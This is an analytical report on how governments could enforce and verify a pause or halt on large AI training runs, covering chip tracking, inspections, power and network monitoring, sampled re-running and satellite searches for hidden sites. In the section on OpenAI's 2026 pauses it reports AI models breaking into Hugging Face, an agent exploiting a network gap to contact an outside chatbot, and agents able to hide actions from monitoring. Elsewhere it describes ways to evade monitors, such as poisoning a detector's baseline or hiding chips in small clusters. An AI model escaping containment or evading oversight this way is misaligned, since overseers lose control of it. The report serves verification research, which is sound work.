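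Gaming cards would make the count even harder. Some AI developers use them, but Epoch doesn't count them, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether someone could use them to break an agreement. Stores sell these cards to the public, and nobody registers the buyers. Cards in separate homes would not count as a cluster under the MIRI draft, but a small company could put a few hundred in one room and connect them with fast links. To rule this out, inspectors would need a reason to look at any business that buys gaming cards in bulk.

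Cloud computing increases the number of users to track without increasing the number of buildings. The operator of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could rent it out as 6,250 clusters of 16. In the six-month case, only a customer renting a large part of such a site could break the limit, and few can afford that. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, thousands of customers in the same building might each be able to break it. The monitoring body would then need the cloud company's customer records, which show who is working on what, as well as its chip inventory.

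### New chips are easier to track than old ones

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps that very few companies can do. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. It also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale.

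Inspectors at a few dozen plants could therefore record nearly every new AI chip and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to the data center that installs it. If a plant refused, governments could cut off its supply of machines or memory. The number of plants stays the same whatever the limit is, so tracking new chips takes about as much work in the open-ended case as in the six-month one. As the limit falls, the harder task is following smaller and smaller shipments after they leave the plant. Secret factories are unlikely, since a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build unnoticed.

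There is no such bottleneck for chips already sold. Scher and colleagues would require owners to report these chips and would have police and intelligence agencies look for any that go unreported, using sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments control new chips completely, this search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

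The date tracking starts therefore matters a great deal. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chips alone added about 22,000 H100-equivalents a day, enough for another 160,000-chip cluster about every week. Most of these chips go to well-known sites, but each untracked shipment makes the later search bigger. Governments could start recording new chips well before they agree on a halt. This would be one of their less intrusive options, because it involves a few manufacturers and reveals nothing about what anyone does with the chips.

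### Why the number of missing chips matters more than the share

A monitoring body that had located 99% of the world's AI chips would still be missing 380,000 of 38 million H100-equivalents, enough for two runs of 10^27 FLOP in six months. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the same chips could do about 2,400 prohibited runs in that time. One such run would take about 159 H100-equivalents, so to be sure that fewer than that were missing, the body would have to account for 99.9996% of the world's total. No estimate based on sales can be nearly that precise.

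The hidden share of computing capacity can also fall while the danger stays the same. If owners have hidden a million H100-equivalents, those make up 5% of the capacity sold through 2025. At recent growth rates, they would make up only 2% of the 52 million sold through 2026, even if none had been found.

Missing chips are most dangerous when one owner has many of them together. A million spread over offices and storerooms around the world would be nearly useless for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably much lower, because a cluster that size would require someone to have collected nearly all the missing chips. A lower maximum helps little in the open-ended case, where even a cluster of 16 chips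 is too big.

A long halt has the advantage that hidden chips wear out. Epoch assumes that AI chips typically last three to six years, so if governments keep control of new ones, most of the chips hidden at the start should fail within a decade. Owners could make them last longer by running them less or keeping some as spares. A six-month halt would end before wear made any difference.

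## Enforcing a six-month pause on the largest training runs

To enforce a six-month pause, inspectors have to confirm that nobody starts a training run above 10^27 FLOP at any of the few dozen sites big enough for one.

### From the list of sites to the first report

Inspectors first need a list of sites and developers. They could start with the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue above the lower cutoff of 80,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps 40 by December 2026. Governments would then order the companies to correct the list. The list also has to include developers who rent their chips, campuses that a company has linked into one cluster, and any large building due to open before the pause ends.

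Owners then declare how many chips of each type they have, how much power the site draws and who rents it. Developers declare every large run in progress, the computing it has used so far and its planned total. They need to report current runs because the pause bars only new ones. A developer who saw the pause coming could start an enormous run the day before and legally continue it for six months. Governments could prevent this by stopping any run that would pass 10^27 FLOP, whenever it began.

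The companies' own engineers then stop or cap the runs. Letting the companies train anything below the limit burdens them less than allowing only inference, but inspectors have more to check. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose a pause on American companies with almost no preparation.

How often inspectors need to check a site depends on how fast it could finish a banned run. At 40% utilization, the times are:

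| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to complete 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million (about the size of Colossus 2) | 19 days |
| 500,000 | 58 days |
| 160,000 | 6 months |
| 80,000 | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 79 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. At a site with 160,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors visiting monthly would catch a banned run long before it finished. They could miss one completely at Colossus 2, so the few largest sites need resident inspectors or daily readings.

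If a site has shut down, a power meter is enough to verify the pause. If the site is still serving customers, the meter shows only that the chips are busy, and inspectors need technical checks to tell training from inference. Inspectors can use satellite images to confirm that a site has not grown and that no new one has opened nearby, but not to see what the chips are doing. For that, an auditor has to compare the company's job logs with the meter readings. If the logs account for only 100 of the 150 megawatts a site draws, a third of the power is going to something the company has not declared.

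The inspectors report to the participating governments, probably every week or two. They can leave out trade secrets and give only the total for each site, any differences they could not explain and any refusal of access. Disputes need quick answers, because a three-month dispute uses up half the pause. Governments probably could not set up a new international agency in time, so existing agencies and audit firms would have to do the work. The United States and China would each have to admit the other's inspectors or agree on a third party.

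### What a short pause can leave out

Inspectors can ignore most of the world's AI chips during a six-month pause, because small sites are too slow to finish a banned training run in that time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete only about 6% of one. Someone would have to link sixteen such clusters to finish before the pause ended. Inspectors could look for this by asking the few companies with that many chips how they have connected their sites. Universities, hospitals and small cloud firms would not have to report anything.

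Governments also don't have to search for secret construction, because a large data center usually takes more than six months to build. There are exceptions, such as xAI, which got its first 100,000 chips in Memphis running in about four months in 2024 by moving into an old factory. But a violator who matched that speed, starting on the first day, would have only two months left for training, enough for 100,000 H100s to complete about a fifth of a banned run. Sites that are nearly finished when the pause begins are a bigger worry, but most of them are visible in satellite images.

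The limit on computing can stay fixed for the whole six months. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Over six months, the computing needed falls by a factor of about 1.7, and drafters can allow for that by setting the limit a little lower at the start. Even if methods improve tenfold a year, the factor is only about 3. Over five years, the same two rates give factors of about 240 and 100,000, which are far too large to allow for in advance.

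A short pause can also leave research alone, although this freedom lets companies prepare for their next run.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest real cases are the pauses OpenAI imposed on itself after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from doing research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, on the newest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued so that staff could study how the models behaved.

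The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent working on a training task found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (summarized in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The pause also covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

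OpenAI mostly verified its own pause. An internal safety advisory group can review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outside inspector is known to have confirmed that the runs stopped. The company announced only on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for three weeks that the company was still paused.

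Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that neither organization had verified the fixes.

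The September incident also shows how long it can take to stop a job. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs, and if it fails, the models stop too.

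These delays matter a great deal when a model is attacking another computer, but much less when governments are enforcing a compute limit. Two and a half hours is about half a percent of the time Colossus 2 would need for a banned run. The Control Room blocks model output, which reinforcement learning needs. But pre-training mostly processes existing text, so governments would need a different switch to stop it, or would have to order the engineers to do so.

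OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced training at short notice and start again, but not whether one company could prove to another that it had stopped. OpenAI wanted time to repair its defenses, so it had little reason to cheat, and no competitor's plans depended on believing that it had stopped. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a pause between rivals, each company would gain by continuing in secret while the others stopped.

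### Publishing how companies use their chips

To give rivals better evidence, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much of their computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs these audited reports, because a company could otherwise do banned work on chips that nobody is watching.

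*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched. For inference, it would include the model, the amount of text processed and a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one. The company would also record whether the results fed back into training.

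The company would then convert the chip-hours to a common unit and use people and AI to classify the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its method, its estimated error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. In one example, a deliberate slowdown reduces capabilities research from 64% of computing to 19% and raises the share going to customers from 19% to 51%.

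Auditors would check that a company is using the computing they can see in the way it claims, which requires access to its logs and some of its projects. Even honest staff can misclassify a project, since much safety research also makes models more capable. Auditors would also check that the company has no hidden computing, which requires an independent count of its chips, including rented ones.

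Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to get around it. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have 120,000 unaccounted for. In six months those chips could do about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is three quarters of a banned run if the limit is 10^27. With 8-bit numbers, they could finish one. The disclosures would therefore leave little or no margin at that limit. If the limit were 10^24, the same chips could complete about 750 banned runs.

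A six-month pause needs only part of this system. Auditors have to find out whether any run is too large, which they can tell from the chip-hours and the links between jobs. They don't have to decide whether a project counts as safety research, and they rarely need to read transcripts. But the two-week schedule might be too slow for the largest sites. Colossus 2 could finish a banned run in about ten days using 8-bit numbers, so auditors might learn of it only after the model existed.

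### Whether six months is long enough to matter

Critics object that companies would spend the pause getting ready for their next run. They could test better methods on small models, prepare data and install more chips. Lifland warns that delaying only the training runs lets unused software improvements build up, which could lead to a burst of progress when training resumes, or spread to other developers in the meantime. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) objects that halting progress and later resuming it from a worse position looks like a blunder.

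The objection is largely right about the delay. Suppose a six-month pause delays the start of a company's 10^27 FLOP run, which would have taken six months. If the company's computing capacity grows at the recent worldwide rate of 2.6 times a year, it will have 1.6 times as many H100-equivalents when the pause ends. It could then finish the run in under four months and would get its model less than four months late. If better methods also cut the computing it needs by a factor of 1.7, the delay shrinks to about two months. A company that was short of chips or ideas when the pause began might lose almost no time.

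Defenders of a short pause can reply that the time is useful even if the delay is small. OpenAI's eleven-day pause is some evidence for this. During the pause, the company had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. It also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

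In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) make a similar argument about a longer delay. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would postpone a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and would use the time to build a more lasting system, such as MIRI's international agreement.

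During a six-month pause, governments could compile the first official list of large AI sites, compare meter readings with job logs, and learn which discrepancies have innocent explanations. Inspectors would learn how much access they need, and companies would learn whether inspectors can keep secrets. Rival governments could gain some trust in each other, but only if they inspect each other's sites or accept the same auditors. OpenAI's pauses, for example, improved its defenses but gave the Chinese government no reason to trust an American declaration.

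This reply depends on what happens after the pause ends. If the inspectors leave and the declarations lapse, the list of sites will soon be out of date, since the world's AI computing grows by about 8% a month. Governments could let training resume but keep requiring companies to report their chips and largest runs, so that a second pause could begin with a current list. Companies would probably resist even that, but it would be far less intrusive than keeping inspectors on site.

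## Checking what chips do when data centers stay on

The easiest rule to check at a data center is that everything must be off. An inspector can confirm this by reading the electricity meter and looking at the machines, without learning anything about anyone's code, data or customers. If the owner may use the chips for some purposes but not others, the inspector has to find out what they are computing, which requires much closer access to information the owner wants to keep private. A long halt tends to force a move to this second kind of rule, because few owners could afford to leave their chips idle for years.

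### What a shutdown would cost

At the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the 38 million H100-equivalents running in early December 2026 would be worth about $1.2 trillion. That is probably too high, since newer chips give more computing for the money, but it leaves out the buildings and their power supply. If chips last three to six years, as Epoch AI assumes, six months of idleness would waste between a twelfth and a sixth of their useful life, or roughly $100 billion to $200 billion. Five years of idleness would waste most or all of their useful life. The companies would also lose revenue, and their customers would lose chatbots, coding tools and any products they had built on them.

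The broader the halt, the sooner closing data centers becomes unbearable. Governments could enforce a pause on runs above 10^27 FLOP by closing a few dozen large sites, and smaller sites could take over some of their customers. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, governments would have to close nearly every AI cluster in the world to keep inspection this simple.

MIRI's draft lets people go on using existing models, so inspectors would have to check workloads from the first day. The draft keeps shutdown as a fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that chips whose work nobody can verify are powered down, and inspectors keep confirming that the chips stay off. They expect a complete shutdown to work even if every other method fails, because someone can cut the power to a whole building from one point. They see better methods mainly as a way to make shutdowns unnecessary.

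Those methods are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check on them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the sites reopen.

The inspectors' task then depends on what the halt still allows. If it allows only inference, any training is a breach. If it allows some training, as both reference cases do, inspectors also have to measure how much. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, says it is even harder to catch someone who uses an approved model for a banned purpose. Inspectors can do that only by checking what people ask the model to do.

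### The main methods

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays secret | Chips covered | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and resident inspectors | Whether chips move and who handles them; with access to company records, almost everything | Very little, if inspectors can read the records | All | Usable now |
| Limits on connections | How the machines are wired | Everything they compute | All | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
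| Power measurement | Whether a chip's power use looks like the declared work | Code, data and models | Any chip with a sensor attached | Laboratory test on one chip |
| Network taps | A fingerprint of all data entering or leaving | The data, except in an audit | All chips behind the tap | Design and early pilot |
| Re-running declared work | Whether sampled work matches its description | Everything but an agreed result | All, in principle | Pilot on one rack |
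| Secure features on the chip | Location, or which work the chip did | Depends on the design | Mainly new chips | Location tool announced; workload checks still in development |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could immediately send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. Inspectors would then know where the chips are, but not what the chips are being used for.

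AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes to fill this gap with "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could also question employees and use AI to search the records. Much of the evidence already exists, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

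Whole-lab inspection is the most intrusive method in the table and also the most practical for a halt that starts soon. It could expose trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal them fairly easily. That argument is plausible for a company's research, but much less reassuring for a data center that also does military or intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that future agreements may have to cover such work too. Whole-lab inspection also suits a few large companies far better than 200,000 owners of a few servers each.

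Limiting the connections between machines reveals much less to inspectors. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would check the cables and would not need to see any code.

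Whether this works depends on the compute limit. At 40% utilization, a group of 128 H100s would need about 620 years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, but only about seven and a half months to reach 10^24. A six-month halt would therefore end shortly before any group could reach the lower limit. In five years, each group could complete eight banned runs of that size on its own. Newer chips would be faster, and researchers are getting better at training over slow connections.

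In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of the declared work, in this case inference and idle time, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Earlier programs had learned from examples of banned work instead, and Kimpson reports that one of them caught only 43% of training disguised in a way its examples didn't cover.

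Monitoring a data center is much harder than monitoring one chip. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if every chip at a site with 160,000 chips gave one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 18,000 an hour. The operator can also spoil the original recording by secretly running some training on the chip while inspectors record its normal work. The program may then treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign that something is wrong. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adapts, as a government trying to cheat would.

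Network taps record what enters and leaves a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that computes hashes of all this traffic, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. If inspectors later ask to audit some of it, they can detect a doctored version because its hash would not match. The gateway also removes ways to hide messages in the traffic, such as varying the exact timing of each packet of data.

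The gateway makes it harder to send a secretly trained model out of the building unnoticed, but it does not prevent the training itself. Someone could still try to carry the finished model out on a disk, so guards have to watch the doors. The gateway also has to be the only connection to the outside.

Features built into the chip could replace some of these people and cables. Nvidia's new location tool covers 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), but the company has given no start date. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the tool is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The tool might show that someone has smuggled a chip abroad, but not what the chip is computing.

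Scher and Thiergart describe checking what each AI chip is doing by adding a secure processor next to it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. If someone opened the sealed case, the device would destroy the chip. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The larger problem is that Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a security processor made by an American company, and American officials would have the same doubt about one made in China. Cankaya would treat any foreign-made processor as untrusted even after an inspection.

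### Checking by sampling

Re-running all of a data center's work would take about as much computing as the original. Inspectors can instead divide the recorded work into equal segments, pick some at random and run them again to see whether they produce the recorded results. If a fraction f of the segments is banned work and inspectors re-run n segments, their chance of catching at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

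If a fraction f of the work is banned, each segment inspectors pick at random has a 1 − f chance of being permitted, and the chance that all n segments they pick are permitted is (1 − f)^n. If 1% of the work is banned and inspectors re-run 300 segments, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one banned segment. That chance is almost the same whether the site has run a million segments or a billion. Catching something ten times rarer with the same confidence takes roughly ten times as many checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence.

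A lower compute limit means inspectors need more checks, because a run that breaks it can take up a smaller share of the computing. Over six months, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take up about 11% of the computing at a site the size of Colossus 2, so 27 random checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only about 0.01%, so they would need about 28,000 checks. If that smaller run could be anywhere in the world, they would have to sample the work of all AI chips and would need more than 700,000 checks.

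Machines can handle those numbers. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of workloads a day. The calculations would be much easier than installing and guarding the equipment in every server room that could break the lower limit.

The longer a violation lasts, the more likely inspectors are to catch it. A violator who keeps using 1% of a site's computing for banned work and faces 300 new checks every month has about a one in 8,500 chance of going undetected for three months. Cheating briefly would improve those odds, but at the higher limit a brief run requires a very large share of the site's computing.

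Sampling catches false descriptions of recorded work, but it cannot find banned work that the operator leaves out of the log. Inspectors draw only from recorded segments, so if none of those is banned, f in the formula is zero and no number of checks will find anything. To find unrecorded work, inspectors have to compare the log with evidence the operator does not control, such as the number of chips, their power use and the traffic through the network taps.

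An honest operator can also fail a check, because the same AI computation does not always give the same result and hardware makes occasional errors. Cankaya points out that a mismatch might come from a cheater, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. If one check in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, 28,000 checks would produce 28 false alarms. Inspectors would soon wreck the agreement if they treated every failure as a breach, but they could not excuse them all without letting cheaters escape detection. Cankaya wants the parties to find the common errors in advance and agree on steps for investigating the rest, with the operator revealing more at each step.

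The re-running must also happen somewhere both sides trust. In Cankaya's design, the data never leaves the monitored site. The operator puts the chosen segments into a sealed-off computer system, which reports only what the parties agreed to reveal, such as whether a job was training or inference. Since neither side trusts the other's chips, several different computers repeat the calculation and compare results.

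Cryptography might eventually remove the need to re-run anything. An operator could attach to an answer a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it, without revealing the model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the best such methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a faster approach called FlashProve, which the company thinks could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. These proofs would not reveal work that the operator never mentioned, and they do not cover training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang find no technical means of verifying training, although they dispute the common view that proofs of training are impractical for the largest models.

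### Fewer inspectors, more permanent equipment

If taps and automatic re-running worked, foreign officials would no longer need to read a company's messages or watch its engineers work. But the data center's owner would have to accept equipment that runs all the time and that it is not allowed to touch.

Cankaya's system is meant to protect secrets, but it still requires people in the building. Someone must continuously monitor who enters the data center and which devices they handle. Sensors would detect radio signals and sounds that might carry data out, and inspectors would open randomly chosen components to check them. Watching doors and cables reveals less about the company than watching code would, but it is not much less intrusive for the technicians who work there.

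Cankaya wants all this to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For $1.2 trillion of chips, those limits would be $120 billion and $12 billion. Spending even $12 billion would make little sense for a six-month pause, but it looks much more reasonable if the alternative is to leave the chips off for years.

The equipment could also be used for more than its original purpose. Cankaya wants the taps to collect enough detail for inspectors to check new rules without installing new hardware. This is sensible in a long halt, where rules will change, but a system installed to detect training could later check what customers ask. Some on-chip designs go further and stop the chip from working unless an authority keeps renewing its license, a power that a government could abuse. When a halt ends, inspectors can leave and technicians can unplug the taps, but a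 lock inside a chip may remain for the life of the chip.

### How soon rivals could use these methods

The people building the tools are fairly optimistic. Cankaya aims for a system made from off-the-shelf parts that technicians could add to existing data centers in weeks or months. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their gateway in a few months. Amodo, a hardware company, describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* its pilot combining network taps with re-running on one rack of H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, has set up racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack, and the team will publish both failures and successes.

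A working rack is not yet a system that the United States and China would trust with their security. Skeptics quoted by AI Frontiers point out that a government could fake workloads, physically extract a chip's secret keys or flip bits with a laser, and they expect defenses to take years of research. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the technical methods needed years of work, though they argued that physical access could often replace them.

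The skeptics seem right about the timing. Kimpson's result comes from one chip and Amodo's pilot from one rack, while the smallest site that matters in the six-month case has tens of thousands of chips. But AI Frontiers is also right that governments willing to admit each other's inspectors would not have to wait. A long halt would therefore probably start with the heaviest human inspection or a complete shutdown, and the methods that protect secrets would come later, if at all.

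Builders also disagree about which methods to develop first. Many favor checking that chips do only inference, because that is easier than checking how much training they do. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports this work but warns against putting most of the effort into it, because verifying training would allow some development to continue. If only inference can be verified, a halt has to ban all training on the chips it covers, including training for the safety tests and medical systems that MIRI's draft would exempt.

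AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that the most robust way to stop more powerful AI is to stop making the chips, and that technical verification is more complicated and less robust, according to openparliament.ca. Inspectors could check a closed chip factory almost as easily as a data center that is off, and there are far fewer factories. But the 38 million H100-equivalents already running would last several more years, and in that time governments would still have to switch them off or find out what they were doing.

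## Finding undeclared sites: what can be seen from outside

Cameras, power sensors and network taps work only in buildings that inspectors know about. A government that wanted to break a halt would probably leave a site off its declaration, and other governments would have to find it. They can start with satellites, which they can use without anyone's permission. But a small enough site looks like any other building from above, and finding it takes records, informants or access to the building.

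### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. For each problem, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the facility size below which the available methods stop working.

They find no such size for monitored sites or new chips. Inspectors can watch a known chip, or cut its power, whether it shares a building with 15 others or 150,000, although a lower limit means more buildings and higher costs. Governments can also follow new chips from the few plants that make them, whatever the limit is. Small secret chip factories might become practical if simpler chips were ever enough to break the limit. But such a factory would still be bigger than the sites that could use its chips, so inspectors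 would lose track of the sites before the factory.

Undeclared sites get harder to find as they shrink, because a small site looks more like an ordinary building and could be in many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection breaks down below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owner makes no effort to hide them. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of their paper, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a banned run needs more chips than that.

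A banned run in the six-month case takes 80,000 to 160,000 H100s, which is well above this size. The 16-chip clusters in the open-ended case are about 600 times too small. A six-month halt with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have the same problem, because 159 H100s can reach that limit within the six months. Inspectors therefore need more than satellites from the first day if the limit is low, but only later if it is high, once smaller sites can break it.

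### What the cooling equipment gives away

Satellite images can show the equipment that removes heat from chips, though not the chips themselves. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. To remove its 10 megawatts of heat, it needs rows of cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

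A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units look like the air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings. A drone could take sharper pictures than a satellite, but they would still show only an ordinary air conditioner, and the drone would need access to the country's airspace.

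The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built to recognize data centers in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so we don't know whether the program would find a site of 6 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their breaking point is based on this single open-source analysis. Governments might find smaller sites with more effort or with the tools of an intelligence agency.

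The result could also be too optimistic, because a program that finds every data center may flag many other buildings. If it screened a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the program's false alarm rate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is much more cautious. It focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Even a very large data center may look too generic for an analyst to find without already knowing where it is. Water-cooled chillers are often indoors, and clouds can block the view. The assessment is based on commercial and free images, so a government with its own satellites could probably do better. Still, 10 megawatts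 looks optimistic for a worldwide search, as opposed to checking a building that someone already suspects.

Satellites are better at detecting construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Even for data centers on the seabed, satellites are most useful during construction and maintenance, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, and old images are easier to get than new ones, so inspectors could search images from the years before a halt for unexplained construction.

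Newer chips also do more computing for the same heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, or about 8,400 per 10 megawatts. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 23,000 per 10 megawatts. If a halt began in 2028, inspectors would therefore be looking for sites that are no easier to see than today's but have nearly three times the computing capacity.

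### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be deliberately hidden, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They admit they have not studied concealment in much depth. The top of their range matters even for the six-month case, because it exceeds that case's lower cutoff of 80,000.

An owner could hide the chips in an old factory or underground and generate electricity on site, so that no power company has a record of its use. But the generators can be visible from the air. In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although its permits covered only 15. Monitoring a site's internet traffic would reveal little, because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the training network from the internet.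 Sensors that detect vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibrations.

Splitting up the chips may be easier than hiding a large site. Scher and Thiergart think a government that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. Twenty clusters, or 100,000 chips, could be used together for one training run, and a government could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive. Training across distant sites at this scale is still difficult, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical enough for a determined state. They would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centers. A search for data centers would also disturb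 many owners unnecessarily, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data center power use when they wrote in 2024.

The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader's comment on the project's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range. Of the 38 million H100-equivalents running now, that would be 38,000 to 530,000. The high end could complete three banned runs of 10^27 FLOP in six months. The estimate assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently, and the project is very unsure of its analysis of secret programs.

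### From satellites to searching buildings

As sites get smaller, inspectors need more help from people on the ground and learn more about people who have nothing to do with AI.

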